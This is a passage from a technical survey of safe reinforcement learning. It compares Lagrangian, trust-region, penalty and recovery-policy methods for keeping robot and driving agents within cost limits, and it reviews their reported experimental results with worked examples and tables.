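| 3 | 60% | 7.50 | 30% | 6.00 |
| 4 | 25% | 8.25 | 10% | 5.00 |
| 8 | 0% | 6.25 | 10% | 3.75 |
| 12 | 0% | 4.25 | 10% | 4.06 |
| 16 | 16% | 3.59 | 10% | 3.98 |

With the ordinary update, Stooke and colleagues saw oscillations or slow overshoot in most of the robot tasks they tried. The proportional term damped them over a wide range of K_I. Raising K_I alone also removed them, but λ then jumped between extremes and the return fell. The derivative term prevented overshoot because it acts before the cost reaches the limit. *Saute RL* (2022), which proposes a rival method, reports no significant difference between PID control and the ordinary update on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

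The correct λ, like the correct fixed penalty, depends on the units of reward. If all rewards are multiplied by ten, λ has to settle at 40 instead of 4, which takes longer with the old settings. Stooke and colleagues rescaled the cost's influence on each update to match the reward's. Training then ran almost identically when rewards were a tenth or ten times their original size.

### Putting the cost into the reward

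*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) gives the policy the reward r − λc at each step, so an ordinary critic can learn the combined value. The critic learns fastest, the policy more slowly and λ slowest. In *SafeRL-Kit*, a software package for autonomous driving, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) likewise set the learning rate for λ 30 times lower than the policy's. Convergence proofs rely on this order, but Stooke and colleagues point out that many policies may then break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

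A combined critic becomes outdated whenever λ changes. Suppose an action has an expected reward of 4 and an expected cost of 0.5. Its combined value is 4 − 2 × 0.5 = 3 at λ = 2, but 1.5 at λ = 5, so the critic has to relearn it. Stooke and colleagues keep separate critics for reward and cost. Their values of 4 and 0.5 stay correct when λ changes and can be recombined immediately.

Thananjeyan and colleagues implemented a variant that subtracts λ·Q_risk instead of λc at each step, which counts the same accident repeatedly. With γ_risk = 1, a cart that drives on from d = 3 has a risk of 1 on each of its last four steps, so the penalty for one fall totals at least 4λ. The same λ therefore penalises a fall much more heavily in this variant.

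Two methods multiply the reward by a safety factor instead of subtracting a penalty. Honari and colleagues multiply a positive reward by 1 − λQ_risk, so with λ = 1 an action with a risk of 0.4 keeps 60% of its reward. They multiply a negative reward by λQ_risk, so the loss grows with the risk. Their method needs no risk threshold, but the designer still chooses how aggressive the policy should be, which determines λ. *SCPO* (Mhamed and Gu, 2023) multiplies the reward by the probability that the whole run stays within its cost limit, and assumes that rewards are never negative.

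Multiplying the reward by the probability of staying within the limit may not be enough to deter risky actions. If a risky action earns 200 points but breaks the limit half the time, its reduced reward is still 100, far above a safe action's 20. Mhamed and Gu therefore consider raising the probability to a power k, which the designer must choose instead of a penalty. With k = 4, the risky action's reward falls to 12.5, below the safe action's 20.

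### Keeping each update within the limit

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, wanted every policy during training to respect the limit, not only the final one. Their method, CPO, looks for the next policy π close to the current policy π_k:

maximise E[A(s,a)]
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s,a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ B
and D(π,π_k) ≤ δ.

A and A_C are the advantages of an action in reward and in cost, compared with the current policy's average. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities differ. The policies within distance δ of the current policy form the trust region. CPO needs this region because it samples states with the current policy, and its estimates become unreliable for a policy that would visit different states.

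Suppose the current cost is 8 and the limit is 10. If the step with the most reward would raise the cost by 5, CPO looks for another step that raises it by at most 2. It recalculates the multiplier λ for each update, so past violations of the limit do not accumulate in λ. A line search then shortens the step if the cost estimated from samples still exceeds the limit.

Sometimes no policy in the trust region meets the limit, for instance when the cost has reached 20. CPO then ignores the reward and updates the policy only to lower the cost. This recovery update has the same aim as a recovery policy, but it changes the network between batches of experience, so it cannot brake a cart that is already at d = 3.

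Achiam and colleagues prove that an update can exceed the limit by at most

√(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)²,

where ε_C is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, this is 140. A violation on every step would cost only 100 in total, so the bound guarantees nothing at these values. CPO's actual steps are also approximations to the problem in the proof.

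In the experiments in "Constrained Policy Optimization", CPO nevertheless kept costs close to the limit. The paper compares CPO with an accumulating λ, using the same kind of trust-region update for both, so the comparison mainly tests how λ is set. One task rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a wide circle but required it to stay in a narrower area. The accumulating λ roughly met the limit until the robot learned to run, at around iteration 350. The cost then rose too fast for λ to adjust in time. On two simpler tasks, a starting λ of 1,000 prevented violations but could substantially reduce the return.

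A fixed penalty did worse on the running task. With a coefficient of 1, the robot collected reward but incurred a very high cost, and with 5 it never learned to earn reward. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* suggests this is because returns grow during training, so a penalty large enough for a skilled policy can overwhelm the reward at the beginning.

Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a learned prediction of whether the agent would enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This addition almost entirely offset CPO's approximation errors, although CPO came close to the cost limit without it.

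### What the limit permits

Designers often think in rates, such as a violation on 10% of steps. If a policy breaks a constraint with probability r on every step, its expected discounted cost is

r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ).

A rate of 0.1 at γ = 0.99 therefore becomes a limit of 10. *TRC* (2023) writes the limit in this form. The same rate gives a limit of 1 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.999. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 while leaving the limit at 10 removes the constraint, because the total discounted cost then cannot exceed 10 even with a violation on every step.

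The conversion assumes long runs that continue after a violation. Over 100 steps at γ = 0.99, the discount weights add up to 63, so a limit of 10 permits violations on 16% of steps. If the run ends at the first violation, as in Recovery RL, the total cost cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 10 has no effect. Zhang and colleagues let runs continue because stopping at violations kept their simulated cars from learning to drive. Their limit of 0.1 with a cost discount of 0.99 corresponds to one violation per thousand steps.

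As with Q_risk, discounting gives later violations less weight. At γ = 0.99, a policy that violates the constraint on every step after the first 230 has a discounted cost of 9.9, within the limit of 10. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by limiting the undiscounted cost of a run. In one task, the limit was 50 over 1,000 steps.

Both kinds of limit apply to an average over runs, and individual runs can be much worse. In a navigation task reported in *Saute RL*, the average cost under CPO was 16.75, but a tenth of the runs cost 53 or more. Several methods therefore constrain something other than the average:

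- TRC combines a trust region with the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost of the worst runs.
- *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy limits in individual states with high probability. It keeps CPO's fallback of an update that only lowers the cost.
- *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) builds on the same trust-region step. Its title refers to Cantelli's inequality, by which a quantity with variance σ² exceeds its mean by a or more with probability at most σ²/(σ² + a²). If costs average 10 with a standard deviation of 10, at most a tenth of runs can reach 40. A constraint based on this inequality would therefore limit bad runs as well as the average.

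Mhamed and Gu add the cost accumulated so far to the state. In their example, a run lasts ten steps, and the agent may spend up to five of them in a state that carries a cost. The agent needs the running total to know when it has used up the current run's allowance and must leave that state.

### A separate multiplier for each state

A policy can meet a limit on average cost and still exceed that limit from some starting states. Suppose a car starts equally often at two distances from an obstacle, with a collision risk of 0.2 from the nearer point and 0 from the farther one. The average risk is 0.1, which meets a limit of 0.1. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) instead requires the expected cost V_C(s) to stay within the limit from every starting state where some policy can meet it.

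They replace the single λ with a neural network that outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state. For one state, the update amounts to

λ(s) ← max(0, λ(s) + K·(V_C(s) − B)).

If the policy that would be best without the limit stays below it from a given state, that state's multiplier falls to zero. If that policy would exceed the limit but another can meet it, the multiplier settles at a positive value. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier keeps growing. For a cart that starts at d = 2 and full speed, the risk is 1 under every policy, so with B = 0.1 and K = 5 its multiplier rises by 4.5 per update.

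A very high multiplier thus indicates an irrecoverable state, although the designer has to choose the threshold. Ma and colleagues give the example of a car that can slow down by at most 5 metres per second every second. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres to stop, so a collision is inevitable if the obstacle is closer than that.

They also prove, under strong assumptions, that state-wise limits allow at least as much reward as a limit on the average. If every starting state can be made safe, the two kinds of limit must allow equal reward, because a policy that meets the limit from every state also meets it on average. Any higher reward on such tasks must come from easier training, not from the constraint itself. The cost from each state is still an average over chance events, so some runs from a "safe" state may end badly.

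### One critic, two uses

SQRL, the method with which Srinivasan and colleagues filter actions without a recovery policy, also uses its safety critic in a Lagrangian. While the policy learns a new task, its objective includes the term

ν·(ε_risk − Q_risk(s,a)),

where the multiplier ν has the role of λ. Among the actions that pass the filter, the policy's own preferences decide.

Suppose at d = 3 the policy gives driving a probability of 90%, the side branch 9% and braking 1%. Removing driving raises the side branch to 90% and braking to 10%, so the cart usually takes the side branch, which earns points.

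For continuous actions, SQRL samples candidates from the task policy and checks each one. If 10% of the policy's proposals are safe, ten candidates will include at least one safe action 65% of the time; if only 1% are safe, this falls to 10%. The Lagrangian term helps the filter by making safe proposals more common. When no candidate passes, SQRL takes the least risky one. It then pursues the recovery policy's objective, but can choose only from actions the task policy proposed. Srinivasan and colleagues observed that these actions typically steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the run.

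The threshold controls how cautious the agent is. In a navigation task with a narrow bridge between two lava pits, the agent took the long way round at a threshold of 0.05 and crossed the bridge at 0.2.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that all policies during training on the new task stay within the risk limit, but the proof needs assumptions that they drop in their experiments. The critic must be exact, its training data must cover everything the agent later meets, and every state that is not already a violation must have an action that can avoid a violation on the next step. The cart breaks the last condition because at d = 0 and full speed, both driving and braking take it over the ledge.

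### What a single policy gains and loses

A cost limit suits harm that is tolerable in small amounts, such as wear. Suppose a delivery robot can take three shortcuts that save 8, 5 and 1 points, and each one scratches its casing once. If the limit allows two scratches, any penalty λ between 1 and 5 points per scratch makes the first two shortcuts worthwhile and the third not. A fixed risk threshold would allow all three or none, because they carry the same cost.

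A single policy also avoids the problems of handing over control. It trains on its own actions, no second controller pushes it back from the edge of a recovery zone, and it does not depend on a backup that is removed after training. It can give up a little reward early to avoid a dangerous situation later. A task policy backed by a recovery policy learns to do this only if being rescued reduces its reward.

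The method is weakest before the policy and λ have settled. If λ starts at zero, it rises only after the policy has exceeded its limit, and even the well-damped cart fell too often in each of the first three rounds. Such violations may be acceptable if they only cause scratches, but not if the first accident would destroy the machine. Training in a simulator can let them happen there instead of on the real machine. Choosing λ is also difficult, as Thananjeyan and colleagues found the penalty and Lagrangian methods relatively sensitive to it on Object Extraction.

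*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, by Bharadhwaj and colleagues, uses a learned, deliberately cautious estimate of safety during training. It claims a provable upper bound on the likelihood of catastrophic failure at every training iteration. The same analysis describes a trade-off between safety and how much the policy can improve.

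## How the methods compare in experiments

The original evidence for Recovery RL comes from six simulated tasks and a surgical robot. In three of the simulated tasks, a point moves past obstacles towards a goal. In a fourth, it does so using only camera images, and in the other two, a gripper lifts a red block from among others. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran every method ten times on each simulated task, with a different random seed each time, and three times on the robot.

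They compared Recovery RL with an unconstrained agent and with five safe methods that each train a single policy:

- Lagrangian relaxation adjusts the penalty weight λ during training.
- SQRL does the same and also filters out risky actions.
- Risk-sensitive policy optimisation lowers λ to zero on a fixed schedule, so the agent is cautious at first and pursues reward later.
- The reward penalty method subtracts a fixed λ for each violation.
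- A version of reward-constrained policy optimisation subtracts λ·Q_risk on every step.

All the methods used soft actor-critic to learn the task, and every method with a safety critic pretrained it on the same recorded violations. The comparison therefore mainly tests the difference between using the critic to train one policy and using it to switch between two.

Their score was

(successes so far + 1) / (violations so far + 1),

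counted from the start of training. By this measure, Recovery RL did 2 to 20 times as well as the next best method in simulation. The other methods generally completed the tasks about as often but had many more violations. Object Extraction with a moving obstacle was an exception, because there Recovery RL also had fewer successes than the next best method.

On the surgical robot, the instrument had to come within 2 mm of a target without touching any of the printed obstacles. Recovery RL scored three times as high as the next best method, but Thananjeyan and colleagues compared it only with Lagrangian relaxation and the unconstrained agent. In a second robot task, where the instrument had to avoid an invisible zone, Recovery RL again had more successes and fewer violations than either method.

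### What the score leaves out

Two methods can have the same ratio but very different numbers of violations. Suppose that over the same number of episodes, one method has 99 successes and 9 violations, and another has 999 successes and 99 violations. Both score 10, although the second has eleven times as many violations. A hospital might well prefer the first method because it has fewer violations, and a warehouse might well prefer the second because it succeeds more often.

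The ratio is also very sensitive to each violation when violations are rare. With 499 successes, a method scores 500 if it has no violations, 250 if it has one and 100 if it has four. Recovery RL had almost no violations in the first two navigation tasks, so a few violations could change its lead there severalfold. The paper's supplement plots successes and violations separately, and those plots support the overall result better than the ratio does, since Recovery RL was among the safest methods in every simulated task.

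The score counts only violations after pretraining. The recordings for each of the six simulated tasks contained between 363 and 3,466 violating states, and those for the surgical robot contained 649. Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that these violations are more controlled because people can supervise the data collection. On a real machine, however, a deliberate collision can still do damage. Thananjeyan and colleagues included the reward penalty method, which used none of these recordings, because it was surprisingly effective for such a simple method.

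The rewards in the navigation tasks also made collisions attractive. On each step, the agent loses points equal to its distance from the goal, and a collision stops these losses by ending the episode. If the agent starts 50 units away and moves one unit closer per step, then without discounting it loses 50 + 49 + … + 1 = 1,275 points by reaching the goal, but only 455 by hitting an obstacle after ten steps. An agent that maximises reward should therefore prefer the collision unless the penalty for it exceeds 820 points. The best fixed penalties that Thananjeyan and colleagues found for the first two navigation tasks were 1,000 and 3,000.

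A single policy avoids collisions only if the collision penalty outweighs the step penalties it avoids by ending the episode early. Recovery RL's switch to a recovery policy works whatever the reward, which is an advantage when the designer has chosen the reward carelessly. But the designer could also remove the incentive to collide by applying the remaining step penalties when an episode fails, which might narrow the gap between the methods.

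### Settings chosen for one method

Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned γ_risk and ε_risk for Recovery RL, then used the same values for the other methods so that all of them would train the critic in the same way. However, ε_risk has a different role in each method. In Recovery RL, it is the risk level at which the recovery policy takes over, and the risk that remains afterwards can be far lower. In Lagrangian relaxation, it is the maximum risk the policy is allowed.

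On the cart, with the Navigation 1 settings (a discount factor of 0.8 and a risk limit of 0.3) and an accurate critic, Recovery RL brakes at d = 3 on every approach. If a single policy keeps driving at that point on a fraction p of approaches, its discounted risk is 0.41p, so the limit allows it to go over the ledge on up to 73% of approaches. Tuning λ can partly compensate, because a high starting value keeps the policy cautious until the updates lower λ. The researchers tuned λ heavily, and the best starting values for Lagrangian relaxation ranged from 10 to 5,000 across the tasks.

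On Object Extraction, the methods did not all use the same settings. Lagrangian relaxation used the values chosen for the model-free version of Recovery RL (0.75 and 0.25), while the planner version, which performed best, had its own (0.85 and 0.35). A fairer test would have tuned all the settings of each method separately, with the same number of attempts for each.

### A test in simulated driving

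In 2022, Zhang and colleagues included Recovery RL in SafeRL-Kit and compared it with four other methods on two driving tasks. They trained each method five times. In SpeedLimit, a car earns reward for driving along an avenue and violates the constraint on every step above 1.5 metres per second. In MetaDrive, a car has to reach a series of markers without leaving the road or hitting anything, in traffic twice as dense as in the original benchmark. Episodes last up to 500 steps in SpeedLimit and 1,000 in MetaDrive.

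Two of the other methods were a Lagrangian method and Feasible Actor-Critic, which learns a separate multiplier for each state. A third, Safety Layer, predicts the cost of the next step with a linear formula and changes a risky action by the smallest amount that brings the prediction within the limit. The last was Zhang and colleagues' own method, Exact Penalty Optimization, which trains the policy to maximise

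Q(s,a) − κ·max(0, Q_C(s,a) − ε),

where Q_C is the expected discounted cost and κ is a fixed penalty. Only the cost above the limit carries a penalty. In the cart example with a limit of one fall in ten approaches, each further fall earns four points. With κ = 5, falls therefore pay up to the limit and lose one point each beyond it, so the best policy stops exactly at the limit. Any κ above 4 gives the same result, so the designer does not need the precise value.

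| Method | SpeedLimit: reward | SpeedLimit: steps over the limit per run | MetaDrive: success rate | MetaDrive: violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 624 | 187 | 78% | 14.2 |
| Safety Layer | 652 | 76 | 73% | 12.9 |
| Lagrangian | 566 | 7 | 74% | 9.2 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 632 | 8 | 68% | 3.3 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 685 | 5 | 73% | 4.3 |

Recovery RL had the most violations in both tasks. It also had the highest success rate in MetaDrive, although the differences in success rate were about as large as the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues conclude that constrained optimisation, with the right settings, works better than recovery. They also report that the Lagrangian methods were sensitive to the starting value and learning rate of λ. They describe Recovery RL's violations in SpeedLimit as around 10%, but 187 steps out of 500 is 37%.

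Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors in Q_risk are the main cause. A change they made to the method may be another. Recovery RL normally ends an episode at the first violation, but they let episodes continue. They kept the factor (1 − c) in the critic's equation because it prevents values above 1, so the critic's target is 1 whenever c = 1, whatever happens next.

Suppose a car is so far above the speed limit that it must brake for 15 steps to get back below it. Every action leaves it speeding on the next step, so every action has a risk of 1, and the recovery policy has no reason to brake. Without the factor (1 − c), and with the paper's discount factor of 0.99, braking would have a cost of about 14 and speeding for ever a cost of 100. The original equation, which includes this factor, suits an episode that ends with the first accident, but in SpeedLimit it gives the recovery policy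 no training signal in the states where the car most needs to slow down. The number of violations also varied widely between runs (187 ± 97), as one would expect if only some runs got stuck this way.

The other settings were also unfavourable to Recovery RL. A discount factor of 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1 give a risk horizon of 229 steps, compared with two to eight in the original tasks, and such a long horizon can make safe and dangerous states hard to tell apart. Instead of pretraining the critic, Zhang and colleagues trained it for the first fifth of the run before switching it on. Without pretraining, Recovery RL had done much worse on Object Extraction. The test shows that Recovery RL can fail badly with common settings and continuing episodes, but the test did not include a version adapted to those episodes.

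### Grid worlds with a required level of safety

Goodall and Belardinelli set a target for each task, such as 95% of runs without a violation, and measured safety and return separately. They ran each of nine small tasks ten times and averaged the results over the last 100 episodes of training. In MediaStreaming, the agent has to keep a data buffer from running empty and loses a point whenever it uses the fast connection. In BridgeCrossing, it crosses a slippery grid without touching lava. ColourBomb and the larger ColourBombV2 are grids with coloured goals and bombs, where the rules can require certain actions after the agent reaches a bomb. In MiniPacman, the agent collects food while a ghost chases it.

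The table compares RECREG's model-free mode with three constrained methods on five of the tests. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian adjust λ during training, and TRPO-Lagrangian also limits each update to a trust region, as CPO does. The last column shows ordinary Q-learning with a fixed penalty chosen separately for each task. Each cell gives the percentage of safe runs and the return.

| Task | Required safety | RECREG | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | Fixed penalty |
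|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaStreaming | 96% | 96.1%; −21.7 | 95.7%; −23.2 | 99.0%; −25.0 | 98.6%; −24.1 | 97.5%; −22.3 |
| BridgeCrossing | 95% | 99.8%; 1.00 | 98.2%; 0.00 | 95.9%; 0.00 | 93.9%; 0.00 | 99.8%; 1.00 |
| ColourBomb, second rule | 95% | 99.6%; 0.94 | 96.3%; 1.00 | 94.5%; 1.00 | 96.1%; 1.00 | 99.6%; 1.00 |
| ColourBombV2, third rule | 99% | 97.9%; 26.5 | 97.4%; 11.3 | 96.8%; 19.1 | 97.9%; 21.3 | 94.7%; 22.4 |
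| MiniPacman | 99% | 89.4%; 0.91 | 97.3%; 0.49 | 89.1%; 0.98 | 89.4%; 0.98 | 88.3%; 0.93 |

RECREG has a clear advantage in the third ColourBombV2 test, where it earned the most and no other method was safer. In ColourBomb, the constrained methods earned slightly more than RECREG but were somewhat less safe. In BridgeCrossing, all three constrained methods earned nothing, which suggests that they never learned to reach the goal. That is a failure of exploration and is little evidence of how well they handle constraints. The fixed penalty did as well as RECREG or better in the second and third rows, but fell well short of the required safety in the last two.

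Goodall and Belardinelli say that RECREG reaches the required safety in almost all cases. Whether the averages support this depends on the target for ColourBombV2, which is 99% in the results tables but 97.5% in the list of settings. At 99%, RECREG's model-free mode reached the target in five of the nine tests, TRPO-Lagrangian in four and PPO-Lagrangian in three. At 97.5%, the counts are eight, six and three. The ranking is the same either way, but RECREG leads TRPO-Lagrangian by only one test at the stricter target. Chance also matters, because the measured safety rate of a method that is truly safe in 99% of episodes will typically vary by about 0.3 percentage points over 1,000 episodes.

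The constrained methods may have had looser limits than the table suggests. Goodall and Belardinelli set their cost limit equal to the permitted risk, such as 0.01 for MiniPacman, but discounted the cost by a factor of 0.9, 0.95 or 0.99, depending on the task. With a factor of 0.95, a single violation on step 50 has a discounted cost of only 0.077, so a limit of 0.01 would allow one in 13% of runs. The two Lagrangian methods were unsafe in about 11% of MiniPacman runs. A limit on the undiscounted cost would have matched RECREG's target more closely.

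Goodall and Belardinelli also tested Recovery RL, which they expected to intervene too often. They report its results in a bar chart but leave it out of the tables in the appendix. They set very low thresholds for it. In BridgeCrossing, for example, they divided the permitted risk of 0.05 by the 400 steps of a run to get an ε_risk of 0.000125, whereas Thananjeyan and colleagues never went below 0.05. Dividing the permitted risk makes sense for RECREG, because its risk estimate leaves out the task policy's later actions. Recovery RL's estimate already includes them, so the division makes its threshold far stricter than necessary. If Recovery RL was too cautious in these tests, the threshold could explain this as much as the design does.

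### Seaquest and Safety Gym

For tasks with camera images, Goodall and Belardinelli built RECREG on DreamerV3 and compared it with two other methods that use the same learned model. One was an augmented Lagrangian method, which trains a single policy. The other was approximate model-based shielding, an earlier shield that also tests actions in the learned model. They ran each method five times and did not include Recovery RL in the comparison.

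Seaquest had two sets of rules. Under the first, the submarine may surface only with a diver on board and must not run out of oxygen or be hit. The second contained only the 30-step limit for surfacing with a diver. In Safety Gym, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals and should stay out of marked hazards. Each cell gives the return and the number of violations per 10,000 steps.

| Method | Seaquest, first rules | Seaquest, second rule | PointGoal1 | PointGoal2 | CarGoal1 |
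|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 without constraints | 2,440; 5.3 | 2,440; 17.9 | 22.2; 562 | 20.6; 1,880 | 17.4; 836 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 706; 9.8 | 580; 1.9 | 19.1; 111 | 12.7; 337 | 11.2; 444 |
| Earlier shield | 2,350; 4.2 | 2,480; 2.0 | 16.7; 38 | 6.4; 126 | 7.3; 55 |
| RECREG | 3,140; 4.4 | 2,700; 2.5 | 17.3; 50 | 7.9; 213 | 7.6; 37 |

Under Seaquest's second rule, RECREG reduced violations by 86% compared with the unconstrained agent and lost no return. The Lagrangian method had slightly fewer violations, but its return was about a fifth of RECREG's. The first set of rules is a weaker test of safety methods because even the unconstrained agent rarely broke it, since the rules largely describe good play. RECREG had the highest returns in both cases, but its lead over the earlier shield was within the variation between runs under the second rule and only slightly larger than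 that variation under the first.

PPO-Lagrangian and CPO were also tested on Seaquest, where they had returns below 550 and 17 to 26 violations per 10,000 steps. Neither had DreamerV3's learned model, so it is impossible to say how much of the gap comes from how they handle constraints.

In Safety Gym, the shields had fewer violations than the Lagrangian method but also lower returns. In CarGoal1, RECREG had a twelfth of the Lagrangian method's violations and two thirds of its return. In PointGoal2, it had about two thirds of the violations and a little over three fifths of the return, but the violation rates varied too much between runs to be sure they differed. Neither method is simply better on these figures. The Lagrangian method had a cost limit of 1.0 and RECREG a risk limit of 0.01 per step, so they were set to different levels of safety. Separating the effect of the method from that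 of its limit would require running both at several limits and comparing their returns at equal violation rates.

In Safety Gym, too, Goodall and Belardinelli describe the results of RECREG and the earlier shield as markedly similar. Both shields roughly doubled the training time in Seaquest because they simulate many possible futures before each action.

### Fewer accidents during training

The results above mostly describe agents near the end of training, but for a real robot, accidents during training can matter more. Daneshmand and colleagues counted the falls of three simulated robots throughout training, with ten runs for each. Compared with standard PPO, SafeExplorer had 255 times fewer falls on HalfCheetah, 43 times fewer on Ant and 21 times fewer on Go1. Its final reward matched or exceeded PPO's. In every run on Ant, it reached the reward level the researchers had defined as success,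 which five other methods never reached.

On Ant, 8.7% of the recovery policy's interventions ended in a fall, over 40 times the rate on HalfCheetah. This may be one reason why the reduction in falls was so much smaller on Ant. The quality of the recovery policy thus limits how safe the method can be, although the task policy still learned well on Ant.

PPO has no protection against falls, so the figures of 255, 43 and 21 measure the benefit of having any recovery policy. They do not show how SafeExplorer compares with a constrained method that also tries to avoid falls. Daneshmand and colleagues consider constrained methods suitable when some failures are acceptable, but their own aim is to have as few falls as possible.

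The figures also apply only when the recovery policy already exists. SafeExplorer can use a controller that plans with known equations of motion or a network trained with soft actor-critic, and training such a network also causes falls. Daneshmand and colleagues account for this separately. On Go1, SafeExplorer avoids about 95% of the falls in one PPO run, so it reduces total falls if building the controller causes fewer falls than that. This condition is easy to meet if the controller learns in simulation or is reused for several tasks. The designer must also choose a safe region for each robot. Daneshmand and colleagues do not claim that the method is ready for hardware, because they trained on amounts of data that are practical only in simulation.

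Li and colleagues did train on hardware. A Franka robot arm had to push fragile objects without hitting a wall, push an object past a moving obstacle, and kick a ball without sending it out of bounds. On average, Failure-Aware RL reduced the failures that needed a person's help by 73.1% during this training and improved performance by 11.3%. Li and colleagues had already trained the arm on recorded successes, failures and recoveries.

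Li and colleagues' reduction of 73.1%, a factor of 3.7, is not directly comparable with Recovery RL's factor of three on the surgical robot. Li and colleagues counted only the failures that a person had to correct, while Recovery RL's figure combines successes and violations.

### The results side by side

The table lists results that measure violations and return separately. Methods can be meaningfully compared only within the same task. The table omits Recovery RL's original tests because their main result is a ratio. For SpeedLimit, the violation rate in training is the "cost rate" from Zhang and colleagues. This rate presumably covers all of training, because it is higher than the rate per run in every case. If so, Recovery RL's rate includes the first fifth of training, when its switch was off.

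| Method and task | Prior knowledge needed | Violations in training | Violations at the end of training | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL, SpeedLimit | None in this version | 43% of steps | 37% of steps | 624 |
| Lagrangian, SpeedLimit | None | 6% of steps | 1.5% of steps | 566 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization, SpeedLimit | A large enough penalty | 2% of steps | 1.1% of steps | 685 |
| RECREG (exact), ColourBombV2, third rule | All transition probabilities | | 0.3% of runs | 26.3 |
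| RECREG (model-free), same task | How many steps ahead dangers show | | 2.1% of runs | 26.5 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian, same task | None | | 2.1% of runs | 21.3 |
| CPO, same task | None | | 2.6% of runs | 11.3 |
| SafeExplorer, Go1 | A recovery policy and a safe region | 95% fewer falls than PPO | | At least as high as PPO's |
| Failure-Aware RL, Franka arm | Recordings of successes, failures and recoveries | 73% fewer failures | | 11% better performance |

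The methods with the largest reported reductions in risk cost during training also started with the most prior information. SafeExplorer started with a working recovery policy and Failure-Aware RL with demonstrations of recovery, whereas Recovery RL in SpeedLimit had to learn which situations were dangerous while the car was already driving. Part of the difference between the studies therefore comes from information that the designers supplied in advance. A constrained method could use some of this information too, for example by starting from a policy trained on demonstrations.

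### When safety costs reward

SafeExplorer and Failure-Aware RL reduced accidents without losing performance, but in Safety Gym the safer methods earned much less. Li and colleagues give a theoretical account of the favourable case. Let p be the average probability that the task policy proposes a risky action, δ the amount by which safe actions are better for the task than risky ones, and ε_rec the probability that the recovery policy itself chooses a risky action. Their theorem says that replacing risky actions raises the expected improvement by at least

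p·δ·(1 − ε_rec),

minus an error that grows with ε_rec. If one proposal in ten is risky, safe actions are worth two points more and the recovery policy chooses badly 5% of the time, the gain is 0.1 × 2 × 0.95 = 0.19 points per action, before subtracting the error.

The theorem assumes that δ is positive, meaning that the safe action is also better for the task. This is plausible for a walking robot, which earns nothing more after a fall, and for an arm that can no longer push an object it has broken. It is false for the cart at d = 3, where driving over the ledge earns four more points than braking. It is probably also false in SpeedLimit, since the unconstrained car broke the speed limit on almost every step.

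In Safety Gym, the dangerous route also seems to be the fastest. Robots can drive through hazards and carry on, and the unconstrained agent had both the highest returns and the most violations. In CarGoal1, RECREG had 96% fewer violations than the unconstrained agent, but its return was 57% lower. Tests on robots that fall over are therefore a poor guide to how much reward a recovery method would lose in tasks like these.
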